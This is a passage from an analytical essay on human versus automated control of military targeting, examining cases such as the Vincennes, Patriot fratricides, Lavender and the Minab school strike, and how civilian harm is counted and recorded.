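On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis system, a network of radars, computers and missiles, tracked the airliner. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered the missile launch himself, based on what his crew told him, although people often cite the case as a failure of automated defence.

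The crew's first mistake came when an operator picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground and attributed it to the airliner. Aircraft send these identifying codes by transponder, a device that answers radar signals. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says Aegis also detected the airliner's civilian code. The officer coordinating air defence still accepted the military code, because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both. A sailor checked the published flight schedule but missed flight 655, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones. Rogers then received a report that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off.

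The crew also believed that the aircraft was descending towards them at a fighter's speed, when it was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. Rogers ordered two missiles fired, which destroyed the aircraft nine miles from the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. All 290 people on board died.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry concluded that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing. When parts of the findings leaked, Time summarized them as blaming the operators and clearing the machines. The secretary of defense approved the findings and ordered that even an administrative censure be withdrawn, in a memorandum attached to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

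Reading a climb as a descent can fairly be called "human error", but that label does not explain why several trained people made related mistakes within minutes. Cummings's criticism of the display offers part of an explanation. The navy also had an interest in protecting the reputation of a controversial and expensive system. Kahn and colleagues say that the system correctly identified an airliner and the crew overruled it, which is a little too simple. Aegis had the civilian code, but the crew also had a military code that seemed to belong to the same aircraft.

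A fully automatic system would have had the right altitude. Whether it would have held fire depends on how its designers had programmed it to treat an aircraft with two codes flying towards a ship in battle. The case is good evidence that a crew under stress can misreport correct data to the person who decides, but weaker evidence that removing that person would have saved the airliner.

### Patriot in 2003

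Fifteen years later, crews of the Patriot, another American system, made the opposite mistake and believed a machine that was wrong. The Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Its software classifies what the radar detects, and the crew can either authorise a launch or let the system fire by itself unless they intervene. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005 and described its operating procedure during the invasion of Iraq as "largely automatic".

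On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, after the system again misclassified an aircraft as a missile. Between the two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it without hurting anyone.

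The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several contributory causes. The system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were based on types from around the world and were far broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have made them doubt the classification. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. They had about a minute to decide, longer than the ten seconds often quoted for Patriot operators, but the extra time was of little use because they had nothing to check the screen against.

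The Defense Science Board similarly concluded that crews had been "trained to trust the system's software". It noted that such a design suits a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

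This case supports the scaled view better than either of its rivals. Settings that could be sensible under a missile barrage could be reckless when many friendly aircraft are flying, and the settings mattered more than the crew's power to refuse. Supporters of the empirical view would recommend the same thing, since the evidence here favoured more human work. The case weakens the argument of governments that treat defensive systems as the easy exception, because the preset criteria were wrong long before the crew saw the Tornado.

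Together, the Tornado and Vincennes cases also suggest that neither "trust the system more" nor "trust it less" is good advice. An officer who had learned from the Vincennes to believe the computer would have shot down the Tornado. Both crews lacked an independent way to find out which of their sources was wrong.

### A job that shrank until the emergency

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international security, surveyed 28 air defence systems from around the world for *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), looking for a pattern behind such accidents. They found that decades of automation had turned operators from active controllers into supervisors. The software does the work for most of a shift, but in an emergency the operator must judge whether it is right, often without understanding how it classifies a target, without a separate view of the situation, and with only seconds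 to think.

In January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's investigators said the crew had moved the launcher without realigning it, so the aircraft appeared to come from the wrong direction. The operator could not reach the command centre and fired without permission. A person had full control over the launch, and the rules required a superior's approval, but neither prevented the shootdown once the communications link failed.

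Bode and Watts argue that states have accepted this reduced role for so long that it has become a standard for what human control means. That should trouble diplomats who treat ships' guns and missile batteries as proof that supervisory control works. The study relied mainly on open sources and accident reports, which cannot show how well crews perform on ordinary days. Some crews surely cancel mistaken engagements without anyone outside the unit hearing about it. Still, the finding is consistent with experiments on automation bias, and is a reason to test what operators can do before counting their presence as a safeguard.

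### Twenty seconds and a list of names

Air defence crews can be excused for deciding quickly, because a missile may arrive within seconds. People reviewing targets that software proposes on land usually have more time, and armies decide how much of it they use.

The best-known account concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the software marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. By their account, the army approved its use after a manual check of several hundred names suggested that it was right about 90% of the time, and some officers then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that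 the target was a man.

The officers also said that the army often bombed suspects in their homes and allowed an attack on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. The Israeli army denied much of this. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

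Six officers with direct experience are a serious source, and their accounts agreed on many points, but outsiders cannot check them against the army's records. Nobody has published how many people died in attacks that began with Lavender. The wording of the army's denial is also open to dispute, because a database that ranks people by their links to militants could be used in much the same way as a system that "identifies" them.

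If the officers' account is right, this was approval control in form only. Checking that a target is male would catch the software's mistakes about women but miss every man it had wrongly marked, such as a relative who used a militant's old phone. On the principle view, the officers barely made these decisions.

The account is an equal problem for supporters of the empirical view, because the army reportedly had a test result and acted on it. The 90% figure measured how often the software was right about a person's membership of an armed group. It did not cover the neighbours and children in the building. If the reports are accurate, people rather than the software set the limit on how many of them an attack was allowed to kill, so a more accurate Lavender would not have changed that limit.

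### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps to identify targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams work at once and can prepare targets beforehand.

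O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and there is no final count, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News.

The public evidence on the cause varies widely in quality. American officials have told reporters that US forces carried out the strike, and press reports based on such sources blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found a targeting mistake, according to The New Arab's *UN demands 'justice' after US strike on Iranian school*. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus,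 a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, but this is an informed guess about how the US military works, not evidence about this strike.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but it could be right. If an old database listed the building as part of a base, Maven may have reproduced the error without malfunctioning. The system reportedly also ran Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, as The Next Web reported that month. Suppliers can't learn much from an army's mistakes unless they know how it used their models.

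The Pentagon opened a formal inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it had delayed an intelligence review of the attack, according to CNN's reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. American lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

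The fullest published findings come from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September. Its investigators used satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and interviews, and counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base. They concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile. Two munitions hit the building a short time apart. The second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).

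The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The finding is compatible with the officials' references to outdated intelligence, because an attacker can aim precisely at a building while being badly wrong about what it is. The finding doesn't show who proposed the target, what the approving officer saw or how long the officer looked.

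Without those facts, one cannot decide whether this was automation bias, a failure of record-keeping or something worse. The case still weakens one common defence of mistakes made at speed, because a school does not move and somebody could have checked the building days before the war began. Sari's account of verification fits the case well, because the attackers confirmed the location but failed to establish what was there.

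Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". Software that checked every proposed target against recent images and maps of schools could have raised an alarm here while leaving people in charge. Mixed control would have worked well if somebody had then acted on the alarm, but the reports of ignored warnings are a reason to doubt that anyone would have.

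### Drones that finish the attack themselves

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a small drone and its operator during the last few hundred metres. Developers on both sides have responded with drones that steer themselves to the target once the operator has locked on.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, wrote in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this arrangement raises the rate of successful strikes from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. The lower figures are plausible. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated the same year that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. The higher figures come largely from developers who want orders and officials who want foreign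 money, both of whom have reason to be optimistic. Units may also save their guided drones for good weather and clear targets, which would make the software seem more effective than it is.

A hit rate also doesn't measure whether the operator chose the right target. Suppose operators lock on to a civilian vehicle in 5 of every 100 attacks. If 20% of drones hit, 100 launches destroy 19 lawful targets and one civilian vehicle. If 80% hit, the same number of launches destroys 76 lawful targets and four civilian vehicles. An army that stops after 19 lawful targets needs only 25 of the better drones, but would still expect to hit one civilian vehicle. Guidance therefore saves drones and operators' time, but doesn't by itself lower the ratio of wrongful to lawful strikes. It raises that ratio if the operator would otherwise have noticed the mistake during the approach and turned the drone away.

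No army has published a count of wrongful strikes by such drones. But even a Ukrainian drone developer thought the Minab strike had exposed a familiar risk of semi-autonomous warfare, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

This arrangement is easy to defend on the scaled view and causes little trouble for the principle view, because a person picks each target. A soldier could surrender during the few seconds without a link, when the operator cannot call the weapon back, but a person who fires an ordinary missile cannot call it back either.

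Evidence about weapons that choose their own targets on land is thinner still. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters the year before. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that the drones had chosen their targets during these attacks or killed anyone, though many articles have since called this the first autonomous killing. The Kargu-2's maker has said that an operator must select the target.

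### Why these cases cannot produce a ranking

The table lists the information still needed, beyond total deaths, to compare how often each arrangement fails.

| Case | Who or what identified the target | Deaths | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul | People watching video | 10 | How often similar teams were right, checked on the ground |
| Kherson | People, who meant to hit civilians | About 150 by May 2025 | How often operators refused or held back |
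| Vincennes | People misreading a computer's data | 290 | Similar encounters in which crews held fire |
| Patriot | Software, with crews who believed it | 3 | False alarms that crews caught |
| Lavender | Software, according to officers whom the army disputes | Unknown | Results of attacks on the people it marked |
| Minab | Reportedly software using old intelligence | At least 156 | What the approving officer saw, and the results of other strikes |
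| Ukraine's guided drones | An operator, before the drone takes over | No count | Wrong targets among the hits |

All these cases drew attention because they went wrong. If a Patriot crew had doubted its screen and spared a friendly jet, there would have been no inquiry and probably no headline. Many mistakes also stay hidden. The military counted the Kabul strike as a success until journalists visited the family, which they could do because the strike happened in a capital city full of reporters. If it had happened in a remote valley, military records might still list the ten people killed as a bomber and his associates.

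Arrangements may also differ in how easily outsiders discover their mistakes. Russian operators' videos on Telegram gave the UN commission much of its evidence. A munition that destroys itself may leave no footage, and targeting software could keep a perfect log that its owner classifies. An arrangement may therefore have more known failures because it is more open to outside scrutiny.

Even with a complete list of failures, the failure rate depends on the denominator. In 2003 Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%, were friendly fire. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the same two losses come to about one per 20,500 sorties. A pilot deciding whether to take off might care about the rate per sortie, while an officer deciding whether to trust a launch recommendation needs something closer to the rate per engagement.

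Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). One school hit in 13,500 strikes would be a low rate if every other strike had hit a lawful target, but nobody has shown that. And if nearly every strike used Maven, there are hardly any strikes by the same staff without it for comparison.

The missions differ too. The captain of the Vincennes had minutes to decide while fighting gunboats, the team in Qatar had hours, and whoever put the Minab school on a list may have had years. The death toll also depends on what is hit. The Vincennes killed almost 100 times as many people as the Patriots did, mainly because an airliner carries more people than a fighter jet. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reported that Said warned against drawing conclusions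 about other drone strikes from the Kabul strike, which he called "very unique". His warning is reasonable for rates, but confirmation bias and missed bystanders are not limited to Kabul.

A single case can still refute a general claim. Kabul and Kherson showed that a person at the controls does not always prevent unlawful or mistaken killing, and the shooting down of the Tornado showed that a crew with a veto does not always catch a false alarm. Investigations can also reveal faults that an army can fix, such as overly broad criteria or a warning that reached nobody.

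To find out which arrangement fails less often, armies would have to examine the strikes that seemed to go well. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in whether a human or a machine made the decision. An army that investigates only after a disaster such as a burned school will learn about its worst strikes but not how typical they were.

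## Which casualties and harms to count

Any comparison of human, machine and mixed control should begin with the number of civilians killed and injured. That number does not measure wrongdoing, since civilians can die in a lawful attack and an attack that kills nobody may still be unlawful.

Injuries are harder to count than deaths. A cut from flying glass and the loss of both legs each count as one injury, and someone who dies in hospital a month later may still be listed as injured. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm from military operations, checked five incidents in Iraq and Syria in which the Pentagon said American airstrikes had killed two civilians and injured four. Public records indicated that all four of the injured had died.

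### One hundred attacks or three hundred

A death toll means little unless one knows how much fighting it came from. Suppose an army tries two arrangements in similar conditions:

| | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 300 |
| Objectives achieved | 50 | 200 |
| Civilians killed | 20 | 30 |
| Civilians killed per attack | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Civilians killed per objective | 0.40 | 0.15 |

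B is safer than A per attack and per objective, yet it kills ten more civilians. The figure that matters depends on how the army would use B. If the army needs to achieve only 50 objectives, B should do so in about 75 attacks and kill seven or eight people, far fewer than A would. But if commanders pursue 200 objectives because B makes it easy, the extra deaths are also a result of choosing B.

B's supporters could answer that ten more civilians died for 150 more objectives, or about 0.07 per objective, and that the additional objectives may have shortened the war. That could be true, but they would have to show that those objectives were worth achieving, because commanders decide what counts as an objective and may lower their standards when attacks become easier. If 125 of B's objectives were minor targets that A's commanders would have left alone, B killed 30 civilians for 75 objectives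 that mattered, or 0.40 per objective, the same rate as A.

The empirical view compares arrangements that serve the same lawful military purpose, so the rate per objective suits it best, provided somebody fixes the list of objectives beforehand. The total is still needed to show what happened when the army used the weapon. Deaths per attack is the easiest of the three to calculate and the least useful, because it falls whenever an army adds attacks that kill nobody.

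### Mistakes in both directions

None of these figures covers the occasions on which someone rightly held fire. To include them, assessors can count wrongful engagements per opportunity, where an opportunity is an encounter in which the soldier or machine could have attacked. This takes two rates:

wrongful attack rate = protected people and objects attacked / protected people and objects encountered

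missed target rate = lawful targets spared / lawful targets encountered

Suppose a weapon attacks 1% of the protected people it encounters and 90% of the lawful targets. In a desert where it encounters 100 of each, it makes 91 attacks, and one is wrongful. In a town where it encounters 10,000 protected people and 100 lawful targets, it makes 190 attacks, and 100 are wrongful. The weapon is equally good at telling them apart in both places, but the share of its attacks that are wrongful rises from about 1% to 53%.

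Encounters are difficult to count. A machine can log everyone its sensors detect, but a patrol that walks past 200 people in a market does not record each one as a decision not to shoot. A manufacturer could also lower its weapon's reported rate of wrongful attacks by counting farmers two kilometres away whom the weapon was never likely to attack. A fairer rule would apply the same test to people and programs, counting an encounter only when one of them has assessed someone as a possible target.

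The rate of attacks on protected people and the rate of missed lawful targets measure different kinds of mistake, so adding them together would be misleading. Attacking a protected person breaks the law, whereas sparing a lawful target usually breaks no rule, and a soldier may do it out of mercy or to take a prisoner. Sparing a target can still lead to deaths, for example if a rocket launcher escapes and later fires on a town. Recording what missed targets went on to do is therefore more informative than counting each one as an error.

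Attacks on people who are surrendering or wounded need a separate count because ordinary casualty figures don't show them. The UN human rights office's *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (OHCHR, 2019) allows a record of deaths in an armed conflict to cover either civilians only or everyone. A civilian-only record omits a soldier killed with his hands up, while a full record lists him as one more dead soldier unless somebody establishes what he was doing when he died. The best evidence of that would often be footage of the last seconds before impact. The ICRC fears that autonomous weapons used against people could violate the ban on denying quarter, that is, on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

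Deaths among an army's own forces also matter, and governments care about them a great deal. But counting them can make autonomy look better than it is, since remotely piloted drones protect soldiers just as well. Assessors should list friendly-fire deaths separately because they result from mistaken identification, as in the Patriot cases.

Excess force against lawful targets is easy to overlook because the people who suffer it are enemy soldiers. The law forbids weapons that cause them unnecessary suffering, but lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must capture a soldier when that would be just as safe as killing him. Whichever view is right, an army can record how many enemy soldiers died for each objective and how often a weapon struck a vehicle that was already disabled. If a swarm sends three munitions at a truck and the first stops it, the other two may kill a crew who would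 otherwise have been taken prisoner.

### Harm that comes later

A strike on a water pumping station may kill nobody that day but cause infants to die of diarrhoea in the following month. OHCHR separates direct deaths, which result from the fighting itself, from indirect deaths, which occur when people lose access to things like food and health care. UN recorders have generally counted only direct deaths from weapons, because they can verify those individually.

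Estimates of indirect deaths depend heavily on assumptions. In 2023, Brown University's Costs of War project estimated that the wars following the September 2001 attacks had indirectly caused millions of deaths, using a ratio of four indirect deaths to each direct one. Such a ratio gives a rough idea of scale, but it cannot show which way of controlling weapons led to more deaths. Confusing direct and indirect deaths can also distort familiar statistics. SIPRI notes that it is unclear whether the often-repeated figure of 90% for the civilian share of war deaths, which the scholar Adam Roberts examines in an article, includes indirect deaths.

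Measuring the damage itself is more practical for comparing arrangements for human control. Assessors should record what people lost: how many families have no home, how many hospital beds are gone, and how many people have no clean water and for how long. A count of buildings would give a shed the same weight as a maternity ward. Assessors can add an estimate of later deaths if they publish the assumptions behind it.

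Fear and displacement can be the purpose of an attack, as the UN commission found in Kherson, but they can also occur without an attack. A drone that circles a village all day without firing may keep farmers out of their fields and patients away from the clinic. Surveys can measure these effects, although people rarely know whether a drone has a pilot, and they may be fleeing artillery instead. Some of the fear may come from rumours that overstate the danger, and a supporter of autonomous weapons could reasonably object to counting that fear against the weapons. But even exaggerated fear can put people in danger, such as a woman who gives birth at home because she is afraid of the road to the hospital.

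Harm that nobody investigates or remedies should be reported separately, using the number of allegations a military received, assessed and upheld, how long it took to handle them, and how many families it compensated. These figures are easy to misread. U.S. Africa Command (2025) reported no new allegations of civilian harm for the quarter ending on 31 March 2025, with one case closed and one carried over. A quarter without allegations may mean that strikes harmed no civilians, or that the people they harmed had no way to report it.

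### More attacks and more wars

A weapon can reduce the harm done by each attack and still make war more harmful overall if armies attack more often, governments go to war more readily, machines escalate a crisis, or other groups copy the weapon. The evidence for these effects varies widely.

**More attacks.** Software lets armies find targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that one system had produced 100 new targets a day in Gaza during the war of May 2021, whereas intelligence staff had previously produced about 50 a year. That figure, like the pace of American strikes with Maven in Iran, shows what armies can do, but governments decide how much of that capacity to use, and they change their rules for reasons other than new software. On 30 January 2025 President Trump replaced the Biden administration's policy on direct action against terrorist targets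 with the one from his first term, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). Current and former national security personnel told Allam for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) that the administration had also lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Strikes could have risen after such changes without any new software.

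Autonomous weapons might make states readier to use force, but most of the evidence comes from remotely piloted drones. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, reports survey experiments in which Americans were more willing to support an attack with drones than one with ground troops. These answers are limited evidence about decisions to start a war, because leaders also consider other things. The effect also comes from keeping soldiers safe, which does not require autonomy. Autonomy could add to it by removing another limit, the number of trained crews.

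**Escalation between machines.** In a wargame by the research organisation RAND, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game is weak evidence, though something similar has happened in finance, where trading programs reacting to one another deepened the sudden fall in American share prices on 6 May 2010. Drones can also calm a crisis. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had security professionals play through the loss of an aircraft. The players, who had time to think, retaliated less when the aircraft had no crew. No known war has started through escalation between machines. The nearest case in the Iraq war was the American pilot's attack on a Patriot radar, but a person made that decision.

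**Spread to other users.** Armed groups have repeatedly adopted cheap military technology. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from commercial drones around Mosul in 2016 and 2017, which supports the ICRC's warning about misuse. Targeting software should spread even more easily, because anyone who obtains it can copy it for almost nothing. Direct evidence about autonomous weapons is still scarce, though. A group that only wants to terrorise a town may also not need software that can tell people apart.

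Researchers cannot attribute any of these effects to a particular strike, but they can track how many attacks an army makes each month, how often it starts new operations, and where its weapons turn up later.

### How a death gets into the record

Harm can be measured only if somebody notices and records it. *Standards for Casualty Recording* (2016), from the charity Every Casualty Worldwide (now Every Casualty Counts), describes casualty recording as a systematic and continuous effort to document direct violent deaths. In OHCHR's version of casualty recording, recorders must examine every allegation within their scope. The minimum data for each incident are the date, place and type of incident, the number of people killed or injured, the cause, the victims' legal status and the alleged perpetrator.

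Recorders should normally confirm each piece of information with two further independent sources. One further source is enough if the first is reliable and has direct knowledge, such as an eyewitness. Independence matters because ten news sites may all repeat the same agency report. The UN's preferred standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe" that the deaths occurred at that place and time in connection with the conflict. Recording a death does not imply that anyone broke the law.

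Strict rules for counting deaths keep out false reports but also exclude some real deaths. In Syria, recorders counted a victim only if they had the person's first name, family name and father's name, and the date and place of death. OHCHR warns that leaving out unidentified people can bias the count, for example if most of them are women and children. It eventually stopped trying to produce figures for Syria because reliable information was so hard to obtain.

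Deciding who was a civilian is harder still. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a farmer who fires at a patrol on Monday may be protected again when a missile hits him on Thursday. Every Casualty's *Victim status* reports that 37 of the 40 recording organisations in one survey dealt with status in some way. Every Casualty's *Rules that casualty recorders apply to assigning status* explains that when sources disagree, some organisations publish a range, some follow the majority, and others give priority to sources they trust or discuss the case within the team. Publishing a range is the most honest of these methods. The majority can easily be wrong if most sources support the same side.

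Many recorders also start with a presumption about whether the dead were civilians or fighters. OHCHR gives the example of treating people killed in the bombing of a market as civilians unless there is information to the contrary. An army might instead presume that men near a known fighter were fighters too. The choice of presumption can decide the result of a comparison, especially when the army uses targeting software. If a program wrongly labels a man as a militant and the army relies on that label when it counts the dead, the figures will omit the program's mistake.

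The UN's minimum data also don't include whether a person or a machine identified the target, which is essential for comparing arrangements. The intended target and the methods used are only "desirable" data. Witnesses and doctors could rarely supply this information anyway. Investigators can tell from a crater what kind of munition made it, but not whether an officer looked at the building first, so armies have to record that themselves and share it.

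Armies have other advantages as investigators, including their own footage, intelligence and records of every weapon fired. Outside groups like Airwars have local reports, photographs of the dead and often their names. In January 2016 the United States acknowledged five incidents that it said had killed at least eight civilians. Airwars put the toll for the same incidents at 14 to 21, and questioned the military's reliance on footage from the air, which doesn't show people under a collapsed roof.

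The Pentagon also requires more evidence than the UN to count civilian harm. Its assessors ask whether it is "more likely than not" that a strike harmed civilians, according to the *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. An incident with two credible witnesses and an inconclusive video could therefore appear in the UN's figures but not in the Pentagon's.

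The official U.S. figures for 2025 show how much these choices can change the total. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon found American forces had killed 153 civilians, all in three strikes in Yemen. The Yemen Data Project, which monitors that war, counted at least 238, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). The gap may narrow, because 15 other incidents in Yemen were still under assessment. The Pentagon also recorded no civilian deaths from its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Intercept counts more than 120 civilians killed in those attacks that year, whom the administration calls "narcoterrorists". Both sides agree that these people died but disagree about whether they were civilians. Counting them as civilians would raise the official total from 153 to more than 270.

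### One strike in five

*The Uncounted*, by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal (2017), provides the clearest test of official figures. Between April 2016 and June 2017, they visited nearly 150 bombing sites in northern Iraq, as well as the American base in Qatar where officers made decisions about the air war (Common Dreams, 2017). They worked in three areas that the US-led coalition had bombed during its campaign against Islamic State.

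Khan told Democracy Now! (2017) that the coalition had by then acknowledged 466 civilian deaths in Iraq, in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or about one strike in 157. Khan and Gopal found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the coalition had acknowledged.

The hardest part was deciding which craters were the coalition's, since other forces were also bombing Iraq. Khan and Gopal matched the sites with recorded coalition strikes and tried several limits on the distance between the two. A limit of 600 metres gave 65 strikes, 15 of which had killed at least 54 civilians in total, according to an extract in Transform Defence's *The human tragedies of ‘precision’ bombings* (2018). About one in five strikes had killed civilians whichever limit they used, so loose matching probably does not explain the result.

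The surveyed areas may not have been typical of Iraq, however. A survey of places where people live would miss strikes on empty desert roads, which would rarely kill civilians. But this could hardly explain the whole gap. If only 5% of strikes across the country killed civilians, a quarter of the rate the survey found, that would still be about 700 strikes, nearly eight times the official number.

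The coalition relied mostly on video and its own strike records and rarely considered outside reports, according to The Week's *America-led airstrikes are killing a staggering number of Iraqi civilians*. A military spokesman replied that the coalition was conducting "one of the most precise air campaigns in military history". That may have been true, but precise bombs can still hit the wrong house. Khan later obtained 1,300 of the military's casualty assessments. She attributed the failures mostly to flawed intelligence, confirmation bias and misidentified targets, according to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research programme at Utrecht University.

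An error this large could hide any likely difference between human and machine control. Suppose a new weapon killed civilians in one strike out of ten, half the true rate of the air campaign in Iraq. If investigators surveyed the new weapon's strikes on the ground but used official figures for the old campaign, the new weapon would appear almost 16 times as dangerous.

### What the United States still records

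By 2025 the United States had made substantial progress towards better records. In 2022 the Pentagon published an action plan on civilian harm with 11 objectives and 133 actions, and it issued a department-wide policy the next year. According to CIVIC, Congress had required such a policy and also wrote the new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law. The programme put specialists in the major commands, where they tried to understand civilian life in combat zones. Some acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes.

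The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. Pentagon components then stopped paying for a shared database of civilian harm that was due to start on 1 October, the steering committee stopped meeting, and many of the staff left or moved to other work. By the end of September the Pentagon had not fully met any objective.

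The number of people working on civilian harm fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had 16 and said it needed at least nine, but was left with one. The centre went from about 40 staff to nine. Before the cuts, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given the top commanders three options: losing 65% of the staff, keeping a small office in Washington, or closing the programme. Nine chose the first, two asked to keep everything, and none wanted to close the programme. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

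The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon may not be complying with a policy that federal law requires. The under secretary for policy disagreed that the department needed a plan to comply with the law. Just Security reads the findings as evidence that the Pentagon is already violating the law, and Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, made the same accusation in Congress. In May 2025 the Pentagon had asked Congress to repeal part of the legislation, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Hegseth nevertheless testified a year later that "there is no country on planet Earth that takes more measures" to minimise civilian harm, as quoted by Airwars.

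Acknowledged civilian deaths rose from two in 2024 to 153 in 2025. Former officials think the programme would have saved lives. But the United States also fought a much more intense air campaign in Yemen in 2025, so the totals alone cannot separate the effect of the cuts from that of more bombing.

The loss of record-keeping is easier to demonstrate. In May 2026 the commander of the war in Iran said his forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The Intercept noted that the cancelled database could have helped. The commander told senators there was one active investigation into civilian casualties, after the use of 13,629 munitions. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 18 incidents from 2025 alone that were still under investigation, including three in Somalia, and expects higher casualty figures for 2026.

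Some technical work survived. The centre's staff added a layer of civilian information to Maven and built an AI assistant for military planners. In one exercise it cut the time for validating information about civilians by 97%, according to the Department of War. The department gave no figure for how often the validated information was right, and faster validation does not make civilians safer if the map still shows a school as a barracks.

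The centre also commissioned a study on large wars, which found that armies may have to estimate civilian harm across a whole area instead of examining each incident. An area estimate may be all they can manage when thousands of bombs fall in a week. But it combines the harm from strikes that people planned, strikes that software proposed and strikes by the enemy, so it cannot show which arrangement did better.

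The programme could partly recover. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed 70 full-time posts, and commanders supported the idea. In September, however, the United States did not attend a meeting at NATO headquarters of a multinational group on protecting civilians, although it had co-founded the effort (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

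### Soldiers, civilians and rare disasters

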